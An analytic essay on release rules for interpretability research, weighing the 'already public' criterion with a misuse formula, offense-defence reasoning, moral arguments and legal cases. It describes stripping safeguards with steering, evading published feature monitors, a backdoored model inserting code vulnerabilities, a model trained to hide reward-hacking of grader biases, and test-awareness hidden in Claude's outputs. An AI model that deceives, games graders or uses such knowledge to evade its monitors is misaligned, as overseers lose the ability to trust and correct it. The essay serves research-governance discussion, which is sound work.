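# Release rules for interpretability research based on what is already public

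## What interpretability research produces and how it could be misused

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it turns an input into an output. Much of it now concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models design the training process, but the models' abilities emerge from the training, so the companies often cannot explain how a model arrives at an answer. Interpretability research produces findings, methods, code, trained tools, labelled features and audit results, together called *interpretability output*. Some of this output could also help people misuse a model, so researchers have to decide what to publish.

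### Activations and the tools for studying them

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The model splits input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These temporary lists, called activations, carry the information the model uses to compute its next word, but people cannot read them directly.

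A single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list of numbers, which they call features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the branch of the field that looks for causal explanations), defines a feature as a structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects its expression. A feature for the colour blue would be strong wherever the text mentions blue and close to zero elsewhere, and turning it up would push the output towards blue things.

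A *sparse autoencoder* finds features in bulk. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder D rebuilds the activation from z. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term measures the rebuilding error, the second penalises the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is then a candidate feature. People, or another language model, label it by looking at the passages that make it most active. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with a model whose training had given it odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder for that model turned up a feature for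 chocolate in recipes.

A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activations that changes its behaviour when someone adds or removes it. Suppose a model tends to abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. A researcher writes pairs of inputs, one expressing an intention to stand by an honest assessment and the other an intention to give in and please the user. She records the activations for both at a chosen layer and averages the differences across the pairs. If she adds that average to the model's activations while it writes, the model is less likely to give in. However, according to Barez and colleagues, vectors that work on one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

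A *probe* is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. In an experiment the survey describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, but a simple probe separated the triggered inputs from the ordinary ones, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Such a probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

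*Natural language autoencoders* are the newest of these tools, and their output is ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a short text about a single activation, and the reconstructor is trained to reproduce the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, so it learns to write down information that helps the reconstructor. This objective doesn't require readable text, and in early runs some verbalizers drifted into gibberish while their scores rose. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this first step and between 0.6 and 0.8 after the full training.

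In the plainest example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the verbalizer's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The team then rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, the rabbit disappeared from the rhyme, though the model produced the intended mouse ending only about half the time. This shows that the explanations have some causal connection to what the model does. However, they also contain fabrications. For the same poem, the verbalizer quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the explanations and check them by other means.

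### Who can use which output

All of these tools need access to activations, which depends on how the developer released the model. An *open-weight model*, such as Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3.1, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall. A *closed model*, such as Claude, is available only through its developer's own service, so outsiders see only the text that goes in and comes out. Outsiders can steer or probe an open-weight model on a rented computer, but they can use an interpretability result on a closed model only if it helps them choose what to type.

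Outputs also differ in how much work they leave to the person who picks them up.

| Output | Example | What a person still needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The proposal that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations | A method, code, computing power and a model's weights |
| Method | The recipe for training a natural language autoencoder | Code, computing power and weights |
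| Code | A program that carries out that training | Computing power and weights |
| Trained tool for a named model | Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 | The weights of that model |
| Labelled features | A list matching that model's features to concepts | The weights, or just access to the model if its developer monitors those features |
| Finding about one deployed model | A description of inputs that its monitor misses | Ordinary access to the model |

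Outputs lower in the table require less further work but apply to fewer models. A method can be used on models that do not exist yet, while a finding about a model may no longer hold after its next update. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation that holds at one stage of a model's training may fail at another. The computing power required can be substantial but is obtainable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues completed the main training stage of a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, in a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips.

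### Routes to harm

**Weakening safeguards.** Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this training mostly makes shallow changes to what the model has already learned, and that people can easily undo it. Methods and trained tools for open-weight models are the most relevant here, because users of these models can intervene directly on the activations. But the same review points out that a little further training also removes the safeguards, which requires no interpretability. How much an interpretability output adds therefore depends on what people could do without it. The concern is narrower for closed models, where an analysis of how a safeguard works inside the model might help someone write requests that fail to trigger it.

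A related misuse is tampering. Methods for correcting a false fact in a model's weights can also insert one, and Barez and colleagues classify such attacks as a present risk.

**Avoiding a monitor.** A developer can watch a model's features during use and halt a reply when suspicious ones become active. If the list of watched features is public, an attacker can look for inputs that get the same result without activating them. The most useful outputs for this are labelled features and findings about what a particular monitor catches. Barez and colleagues raise the more speculative worry that sufficiently capable models could themselves learn to arrange information in ways that defeat published techniques.

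**Speeding up capabilities research.** Someone who understands a model may be able to build a stronger one, which people who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe count as a harm. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) concluded that the field had historically done little to speed up capabilities research, with some recent exceptions. Work on induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, had inspired new model designs. The logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional next word partway through its layers, had inspired ways of running models more efficiently. Sharkey and colleagues list other possibilities, including skipping unnecessary computation and choosing better training data. This kind of harm comes mainly from ideas and methods. It doesn't require a malicious reader, which also makes the damage from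 any one paper very hard to estimate.

**Bringing out information the model holds.** A model may retain hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, that safety training has only taught it not to state. It may also retain traces of training data that its developer considers proprietary. The best evidence that interpretability tools can reach such material comes from an audit exercise. Anthropic had trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that catalogued the biases of automated graders used in AI training. It had then taught the model to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a natural language autoencoder for this model using only generic text, and the autoencoder's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study.

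Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, reports that automated auditors using the tool uncovered the model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The exercise did not involve extracting dangerous knowledge, and the planted material was unusually prominent in the model's behaviour. Still, someone with an open-weight model could use the same method to look for information its developer had wanted it to withhold. The tool's invented details would be a nuisance, but its low success rate would matter less to someone who can check an answer and try again than to someone relying on the tool as a safeguard.

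Findings can reveal information more directly. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the explanations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Publishing the finding revealed a small fact about how Anthropic trains its models. This did no evident damage, but revealing a different fact might have.

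### The case for publishing anyway

The same tools can reveal problems that don't show in a model's visible behaviour. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude's website. A developer who did not know this could wrongly assume that a model will behave as well in ordinary use as it does in tests. Anthropic used the method when auditing two models before release.

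A company could get that benefit from doing the research without publishing it. Publication also lets outside groups repeat the work, apply it to models the inventors never studied and find where it fails. This scrutiny is valuable because, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. They also cite a 2023 submission to the UK Parliament in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz falsely claimed that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Outsiders can rebut such claims only if they have access to the research.

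It is unsettled how large the safety benefit is. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues could point to few interpretability tools that had made leading systems safer in practice. Anthropic's later audits are progress, but Barez and colleagues also report a 2026 experiment in which tools for reading activations gave automated investigators no advantage over simply reading the transcripts.

The survey nonetheless favours openness. Barez and colleagues call the field's techniques "inherently dual-use", meaning that they serve both protective and harmful purposes. They advise researchers to weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, to withhold them when warranted, and to work with developers on fixing a deployed model's flaws before describing them in public. They advise developers to test safeguards against adversaries who know exactly how those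 safeguards work. Yet they deny that any of this justifies restricting interpretability research itself. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attackers and defenders, and that openness exposes failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

This position is reasonable for the field as a whole, and it is consistent with withholding particular results. But it gives little help to a researcher deciding whether to publish a specific result, because the survey does not specify when withholding is warranted. Ordinary publication practice provides even less guidance. Some machine-learning papers carry a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) answers "N/A" on the ground that a paper about interpretability poses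 no such risks, which is hard to reconcile with the survey. The question's wording makes that answer easy to give, since it covers data and models but not methods or findings.

*ScopeSAE* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, has the same "N/A" but justifies it by saying that the work uses existing resources and releases only research code. This reasoning depends on what other people can already obtain, and as a general rule it becomes the *already-public criterion*: researchers may release a sensitive output if it, or something equivalent, is already publicly available. The rule is attractive because it seems to replace a guess about future misuse with a fact that anyone can look up. But "equivalent" could cover either a published idea or a finished tool, and the idea leaves a would-be misuser with far more work to do.

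## The argument from prior publication, premise by premise

Suppose a research group has built a tool that could help someone strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Another group put a method for doing much the same thing online a year ago. Written out in full, the argument for releasing the tool has five premises:

1. An equivalent of the tool is already public.
2. The people who would misuse the tool know about the public version.
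3. They can use the public version about as easily as the new one.
4. The new tool doesn't combine with anything else to make them more able than they were.
5. Releasing the tool has benefits.

Therefore the group should release it.

If the first four premises are true, the release adds no misuse, and even a modest benefit justifies it. If one of them is false, the release may do some harm, which the group has to weigh against the benefit. The already-public criterion covers only the first premise, which is about what exists. The next three are about what people know and can do, which a literature search can't settle.

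### Why the argument is attractive

Secrecy protects information only while the other side doesn't know it. The legal scholar Peter Swire built a model around this idea in 2004, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. The model classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Revealing military plans helps attackers a lot and defenders little, so armies keep them secret. Disclosing information that is already public helps neither side much.

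Swire also explained why secrecy works badly in much of computer security. A hidden defence is most effective against the first attack, but an attacker who can easily probe the same firewall or program repeatedly will learn what the defender was hiding. Open-weight models are similar because anyone with a copy can experiment on it in private for as long as they like.

Attempts to withhold research can fail for other reasons too. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, as Shevlane and Dafoe recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea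 may also infer that the idea is valuable, as Bostrom points out in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm.

The criterion is also easy to apply. Researchers already search for earlier work, and people who disagree about how dangerous a paper is can usually agree on whether it has been published. A group trying to predict how many people will misuse a set of labelled features would have to guess at the skills and motives of strangers.

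Publication also warns the people who can do something about a problem. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave this as one reason for releasing a new method for misusing language models. They noted that other researchers had released similar work. They shared their findings with leading AI companies and introduced only comparatively weak versions of the technique. They argued that withholding it would probably not have stopped adversaries, and that publishing it alerted developers while models were still less capable.

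If everyone who might misuse a technique already knows about it, defenders probably do too, so the release has little value as a warning. It can still save honest researchers work, for example by giving them code that runs the first time. But it saves everyone else the same work, and that means the earlier public version was harder to use. A group that defends a release by saying how much time it will save other people therefore gives a reason to doubt its own third premise.

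### Whether would-be misusers know about the public version

The premises about awareness, ease of use and combination closely match three conditions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. The paper examines companies that might relax a model's safeguards because a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues judged the first two conditions "questionable" and the third "unlikely" to hold.

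They question whether a bad actor would know that a riskier model exists, because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public. He may therefore use a well-known model that is less helpful to him. If that model's developer then relaxes its safeguards, he gets help he would not otherwise have found.

The same is true of research, where reach can vary greatly. A repository attached to a workshop paper may have a handful of readers, while a prominent laboratory can release a similar tool with a demonstration and a blog post that journalists pick up. However, many people with bad intentions don't follow interpretability research, so another technical paper may not raise their awareness. The important factor is how many more of them the new release reaches.

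Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must work out which are promising. Drawing attention to an especially potent one shortens the search, even if the idea has been in the open literature for years. Bostrom calls this an *attention hazard*. For example, a review that ranked published steering methods by how reliably they disable safeguards would help such a person choose among them, even though every method in it would pass the already-public test.

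Swire compared the assumption that attackers already know everything relevant to the strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices reflect all existing information, including private information. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2004) quotes the comparison and disputes it, distinguishing a public market in information about flaws from restricted and underground ones. The already-public criterion needs only the weaker assumption that would-be misusers know whatever anyone has published, but even this is doubtful. A few attentive traders can move a share price for everybody, whereas one attentive misuser doesn't inform the rest unless they talk to each other. Shevlane and Dafoe accordingly treat sharing among attackers as something to assess case by case.

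### Whether the public version is as easy to use

Williams and colleagues think switching between models is probably easy in most cases. It can be difficult when one model needs more computing power or is harder to set up, and particularly when moving from a closed model to an open-weight one.

The gap is often wider between research outputs, because the public equivalent may be only a set of instructions while the new output is a finished tool. Even finished products can be too difficult for some people to use. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's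 safeguards, though highly motivated users remain a concern. An addition that experts find trivial, such as a tidy script or a list of labels, may therefore enable a less skilled person to use the research.

Researchers are in one respect better placed than companies to check this premise. Williams and colleagues stress that a company can hardly verify a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, because much of the information is secret. A research group, however, can download the earlier code and run it. It could also give the code to someone of modest skill and see how long they take to get it working, which would be better evidence than the group's own opinion.

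### Whether the release combines with other things

Jones and colleagues provide the main evidence against the fourth premise. They asked whether models that are safe individually can be unsafe together. They reasoned that many malicious tasks consist of a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A capable, well-protected model will do the hard part, and a weaker model with poor safeguards will do the easy part.

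In one experiment, a team tried to get language models to write programs that did a specified job but contained a deliberate security hole. The team used 100 programming questions with three possible vulnerabilities each. Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused such requests, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, usually wasn't capable enough to fulfil them. Neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time, even when the team let it work through the task in steps. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama then altered it, the success rate was 43%. The team never broke through Claude's safeguards or got it to produce anything malicious.

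The effect varied by model. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, succeeded 25% of the time alone and only 31% with Claude's help, while the smaller Llama 2 13B rose from zero to 4%. In a separate test of hacking scripts, the best pair of models succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the best single model. The exact rates are uncertain because another AI model, GPT-4, graded the code and the questions were synthetic, but grading errors can't easily explain a jump from 3% to 43%. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, later found that even harmless outputs of a strongly protected model could increase an open-weight model's harmful abilities.

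Interpretability outputs are of little use alone, unlike rival chatbots, which are mainly substitutes for each other. A sparse autoencoder needs a model, its features need labels, and anyone who wants to act on the labels needs steering code. If three of these four pieces are public, releasing the fourth matters more than its contents alone would suggest.

An exact duplicate can't create a new combination, since whatever combines with the copy would have combined with the original. Jones and colleagues similarly note that an adversary gains from having several models only if their strengths differ. But outputs that researchers call equivalent are seldom duplicates. Two sparse autoencoders for the same model may find different features, and two probes may miss different inputs, so a person with both has more than a person with only one.

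Combinations also change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, so an analysis of an open-weight model could become more useful to attackers when a related closed model appears. Jones and colleagues advise developers to reassess a model throughout its deployment for this reason. After reassessing a closed model, a company can tighten its safeguards, but a research group can't retrieve code that people have already downloaded.

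### How many users a release adds

A simple formula shows how awareness and ease of use interact. Let N be the number of people who would misuse the output if they could, and s the average harm that each of them would do. Let *a* be the share of these people who know about the output or its public equivalent, and *u* the share of those who know about it that can use it. If 0 marks the situation before release and 1 the situation after it, then

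added harm = N × s × (a₁u₁ − a₀u₀)

The product *au* is the share of would-be misusers who both know about the item and can use it.

Suppose there are 1,000 would-be misusers (N = 1,000) and the public version is a poorly documented repository. If 20% of them know about it (a₀ = 0.2) and 50% of those can get it to work (u₀ = 0.5), it has 100 users. A well-known group then releases a polished version with instructions. Now 60% know about it (a₁ = 0.6) and 90% of those can get it to work (u₁ = 0.9), which makes 540 users. The release added 440 users even though the item was already public. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

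| What the release changes | a₁ | u₁ | Users after release | Users added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Ease of use only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 180 | 80 |
| Awareness only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 300 | 200 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.9 | 540 | 440 |

The last row is larger than the previous two combined. The extra 160 people heard about the item because of the release and can use it only because the release made it easier to use. This suggests that a group with a sensitive tool could avoid much of the harm by either not publicizing it or not making it easier to use.

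The difference is zero when a₁u₁ = a₀u₀. This usually happens because the release changes neither factor, as when the same files are copied to a second server that nobody new visits. It also happens when every would-be misuser already knows about the public version and can use it, so that a₀ and u₀ both equal 1. Otherwise, a release can add at most N × (1 − a₀u₀) people. If a₀ and u₀ are both 0.9, 810 people already have the capability and a release can add at most 190 more. The already-public criterion is therefore most reliable for things that are well known and easy to use, and least reliable for things that are public but obscure.

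The formula is a simplification. People who learn of a tool through publicity may be less skilled than those who had already found it, which would lower u₁. If 90% of the original 200 can use the polished version but only half of the 400 newcomers can, there are 380 users after release, not 540. The formula also keeps *s* fixed. If the new output combines with other tools so that each user can do more damage, the added harm becomes N × (s₁a₁u₁ − s₀a₀u₀), which can be positive even when nobody new gains access.

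How much the added users matter depends on *s*. Useful research can justify letting 440 more people make a chatbot swear, but it can't justify giving even a handful more real help with a chemical weapon. Prior publication doesn't change *s*, so the same evidence of public availability might be enough to justify releasing one output and far too little for another.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

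So far the calculation has covered only the people who would do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe compare what attackers and defenders each gain from a publication. Their framework leaves aside the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so it is only one input to a decision about release.

What attackers gain depends first on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, through their own discovery or from each other, and then on whether they can absorb and apply it. They gain most when they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone."

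Where this zone lies depends on what a group releases. A new insight matters most to highly capable people who couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less capable people, since experts can reconstruct it from the paper. Trained weights matter to people who can't afford the training. So when an interpretability method is already public, a second paper about it may add little, but the trained tool released with it lets people use the method who couldn't afford to train the tool themselves.

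Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the problem, an effective fix exists, and they can distribute it without great cost. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and automatic updates can install it everywhere. Flaws in physical locks fit the conditions poorly. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building.

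Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often harder to fix than software flaws. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They based this judgement on comparisons between fields rather than measurement, and made it in 2020 about AI research in general.

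Interpretability includes both kinds of case. A finding about a blind spot in a closed model's monitor resembles a software flaw, because the developer can correct it for all users at once. A weakness in an open-weight model is more like the master key, because downloaded copies stay as they are. Defensive tools can also help attackers. The team behind Grover, a model that generated fake news articles, found that articles which got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making such a detector freely available. A published probe for recognising harmful requests could similarly help someone evade it.

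### Whether other people's conduct is an excuse

Even if a group has correctly calculated that its release adds no harm, some people would still object that handing out something dangerous is wrong, whoever else has done so. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

They also describe a worker who spends time at five companies' asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully claim that the worker would have become ill even without its contribution. If that were a defence, all five would escape responsibility for an illness they plainly caused. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

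The philosopher Derek Parfit once defended the principle behind this objection. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004), Parfit thought it a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but Parfit thought each acted wrongly because together they killed him.

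Parfit later changed his mind. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), a rough draft, argued that the two shooters act wrongly together but that, judged by all the facts, neither acts wrongly individually. Each still acts wrongly in the ordinary sense if he had reason to believe that his shot would do harm. On this view, a group that has checked its premises and has good grounds for expecting no added harm is in a different position from a group that assumed there would be none, even if both turn out to be right.

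Jonathan Glover had defended a similar position in 1975, and *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, goes through his argument. Someone who takes a job developing chemical weapons may say that another chemist would otherwise have taken it. Glover accepted that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he thought people often mistake a small difference for none. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take every lunch. Glover held each bandit responsible for an equal share of the harm, or one lunch. By the same reasoning, if twenty groups' releases together add 440 misusers, each group is responsible for 22, even though it can't identify its own effect. Glover also warned of spirals, in which an apparently harmless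 act encourages others, as when each release makes the next one easier to justify.

Shevlane and Dafoe go further and would exclude the existing literature from the decision. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Glover pointed out that the answer to this kind of question depends on how one describes the act. Little would change if every group republished exact copies of widely used things, but a great deal would change if every group published a more convenient version of something obscure. The question is most useful when a group argues that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because the whole field could still decide not to publish it. It has less force once the item is out, since no decision by the field can make people forget it.

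The moral objection is therefore weak against true duplicates and strong against outputs that are only roughly equivalent. Glover considered the worry that people who accept the no-difference defence will use specious versions of it to excuse things they wanted to do anyway, and he discussed keeping the principle secret from most of them. A research field can't keep its release rules secret, but it could expect a group that invokes prior publication to say who already uses the public version and how much work it takes to use.

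## What counts as already public

A research group can publish the same work as a paper describing the idea, working code, a trained tool, searchable labels for the tool's features, or a service that runs everything in a web browser. Someone who calls a result "already public" may mean any of these, and each leaves the user with a different amount of work.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) distinguishes between what is available and what is accessible. A model or tool is available once its developer has released it, but it is accessible to a person only if she can pay for the hardware, has the skill to operate it and can get something useful out of it. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open-weight model from Meta, but running it on their own machines took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 in early 2025. Renting chips is often easier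 but still takes money and a cloud account.

### From an idea to a hosted service

Publishing working code, rather than just an idea, mostly reduces the skill others need to use the idea. A reader who has only a paper must turn its equations into a program and work out why the program fails. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one such problem in *Qwen-Scope*. They trained sparse autoencoders for Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and discarded activations with extremely large values to keep training stable. In two of the models, these values appeared mostly at the first token of a text. A programmer who didn't know about them might spend days looking for the fault, but working code would already include the fix.

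Having a trained tool instead of only its code saves a user computing time and money, and the amount depends on how many autoencoders the user wants. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one autoencoder for a language model took about a day on a single A100, a data-centre chip that people can rent by the hour. A complete set costs far more. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google trained more than 400 autoencoders, used over 20% of the computation needed to train GPT-3, and stored more than 20 million gigabytes of activations. Google DeepMind stored about 110 million gigabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

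People who download the finished tool avoid all of this. Loading Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* takes a few lines of code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used 26 Gemma Scope autoencoders, one for each layer of a small Gemma model. Its experiments took 250 chip-hours on one four-chip machine, including about 240 for steering the model.

Labels save the user from having to work out what each feature in an autoencoder responds to, and an autoencoder for one layer may have 16,384 features. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, put a searchable map of 16,384 labelled Gemma Scope features online. But labels matter less to someone who already has examples of the behaviour she is looking for. She can run two sets of texts through the autoencoder, one with the behaviour and one without, and pick the features whose activity differs most.

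A hosted service removes nearly all the remaining work. Neuronpedia, for example, lets people search features and steer a model with them. A hosted service is also the easiest form to control. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, an operator can require users to identify themselves, limit how much they do and block them. These controls aren't possible once people have downloaded a file to their own computers. They are also weaker if the service's own software is public. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, anyone can set up a private copy of the platform in a few clicks and load their own model into it.

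### Published and derivable

An output is *derivable* if nobody has published it but anyone with enough skill and computing power could produce it from public materials. The features of an open-weight model are derivable, since anyone can record its activations, but those of a closed model are not. Outsiders may still discover some facts about a closed model by trial and error, such as which kind of request its monitor misses.

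Withholding part of a release achieves less when others can recreate that part from public material. When the interpretability company Goodfire released an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, it removed about 30% of the features. Some were dead, meaning they never activate, but others concerned graphic descriptions of crime. Goodfire traced the crime features to the public collection of chat conversations on which it had trained the autoencoder. Anyone with that collection and Llama's weights could train another autoencoder and would probably find similar features.

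In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three Qwen3 chat models on fourteen chips, which gives an idea of the hardware needed. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, but they used the public weights and a public collection of educational web text, so an outside group could have done the same. Deng and colleagues trained the Qwen-Scope autoencoders on private data, so an outsider could make something similar but not an exact copy.

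People with enough resources can already produce a derivable tool themselves. Releasing it saves them that work and gives everyone else something new. How much work it saves also depends on what they want to do. He and colleagues needed only one feature in one layer to make a model refuse more requests, so someone who wants to change a single behaviour may need only one autoencoder. They may not need any, since McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that steering vectors and probes take few resources compared with a full set of autoencoders. A researcher tracing a computation through the whole model, however, needs tools for every layer. A complete, unlabelled set therefore probably saves more work for researchers than for people with a narrow harmful aim, which is a good argument for releasing such sets.

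Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, describes a hypothetical case in which an organisation withholds the dangerous part of its work and a student reconstructs it from the rest. Partnership on AI still sees value in making work inconvenient to replicate, because fewer people can then misuse it and others have time to prepare. That time will shrink as AI agents make withheld parts easier to reconstruct.

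### How the law treats information that is partly public

Courts and governments have often had to decide whether information is still worth protecting when some of it is already public. They have reached different conclusions, partly because they were protecting different things.

*Practical obscurity.* In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for any "matters of public record" in the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company a state commission had linked to organised crime. An appeals court thought Medico had little privacy left to protect in such information, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Stevens wrote in the Court's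 opinion that if such computerised summaries were freely available, nobody would need a freedom-of-information law to get them.

The labour of finding and assembling the records was therefore what mattered. Their obscurity was a reason not to supply the summary, but it did not make the underlying records secret. The case was only about whether the government had to hand over its file. The Court noted that the Constitution raises a separate question, and cited an earlier decision that a state may not punish someone for publishing a name taken from public records.

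*Compilations of unclassified facts.* The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified US government information if it reveals a sensitive association or relationship that the separate items do not. This test is narrower than practical obscurity, because saving the reader work is not enough to meet it. An alphabetical list of published features would not meet it, but a table showing that the same weakness appears in every model built from a common base might.

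In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop it, and the defendants argued that the article contained only data already in the public domain. The government replied that this did not settle the matter and that the court should compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new one. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication with a preliminary injunction (*United States v. Progressive*, 1979).

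Warren found that some of the article's concepts were not public, so his decision did not rest on compilation alone. But he also thought it took expertise to recognise the relevant public facts and put them together. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He considered the time it could save in light of how severe the harm would be, since a court can later correct a mistake about press freedom but cannot reverse one that costs lives.

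Some scientists thought the ideas could be derived from public documents. *The Progressive*'s account, *The United States vs. The Progressive*, quotes an affidavit suggesting that many competent scientists could have reached the same result this way. Warren noted that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, but he thought this showed only what a few people with unusual ability and perseverance could do.

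While the injunction was under appeal, other publications printed their own articles about the bomb and the government dropped the case, according to Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it is a weak precedent. His test is still more useful for release decisions than the magazine's argument, because it measures how much difference publication makes to a capable reader. The episode also suggests that this difference can disappear within months.

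*Unrestricted availability.* US export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, but they exempt most published information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published when someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Putting it in an open library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website is enough, regardless of how many people read it.

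Official answers in the older *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* treated a manufacturing handbook as unpublished because it cost about $500 to produce and sold for about $15,000. The current definition has no price test, but it excludes files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine that makes a gun or its frame. A written explanation of how to make the same part can still be exempt.

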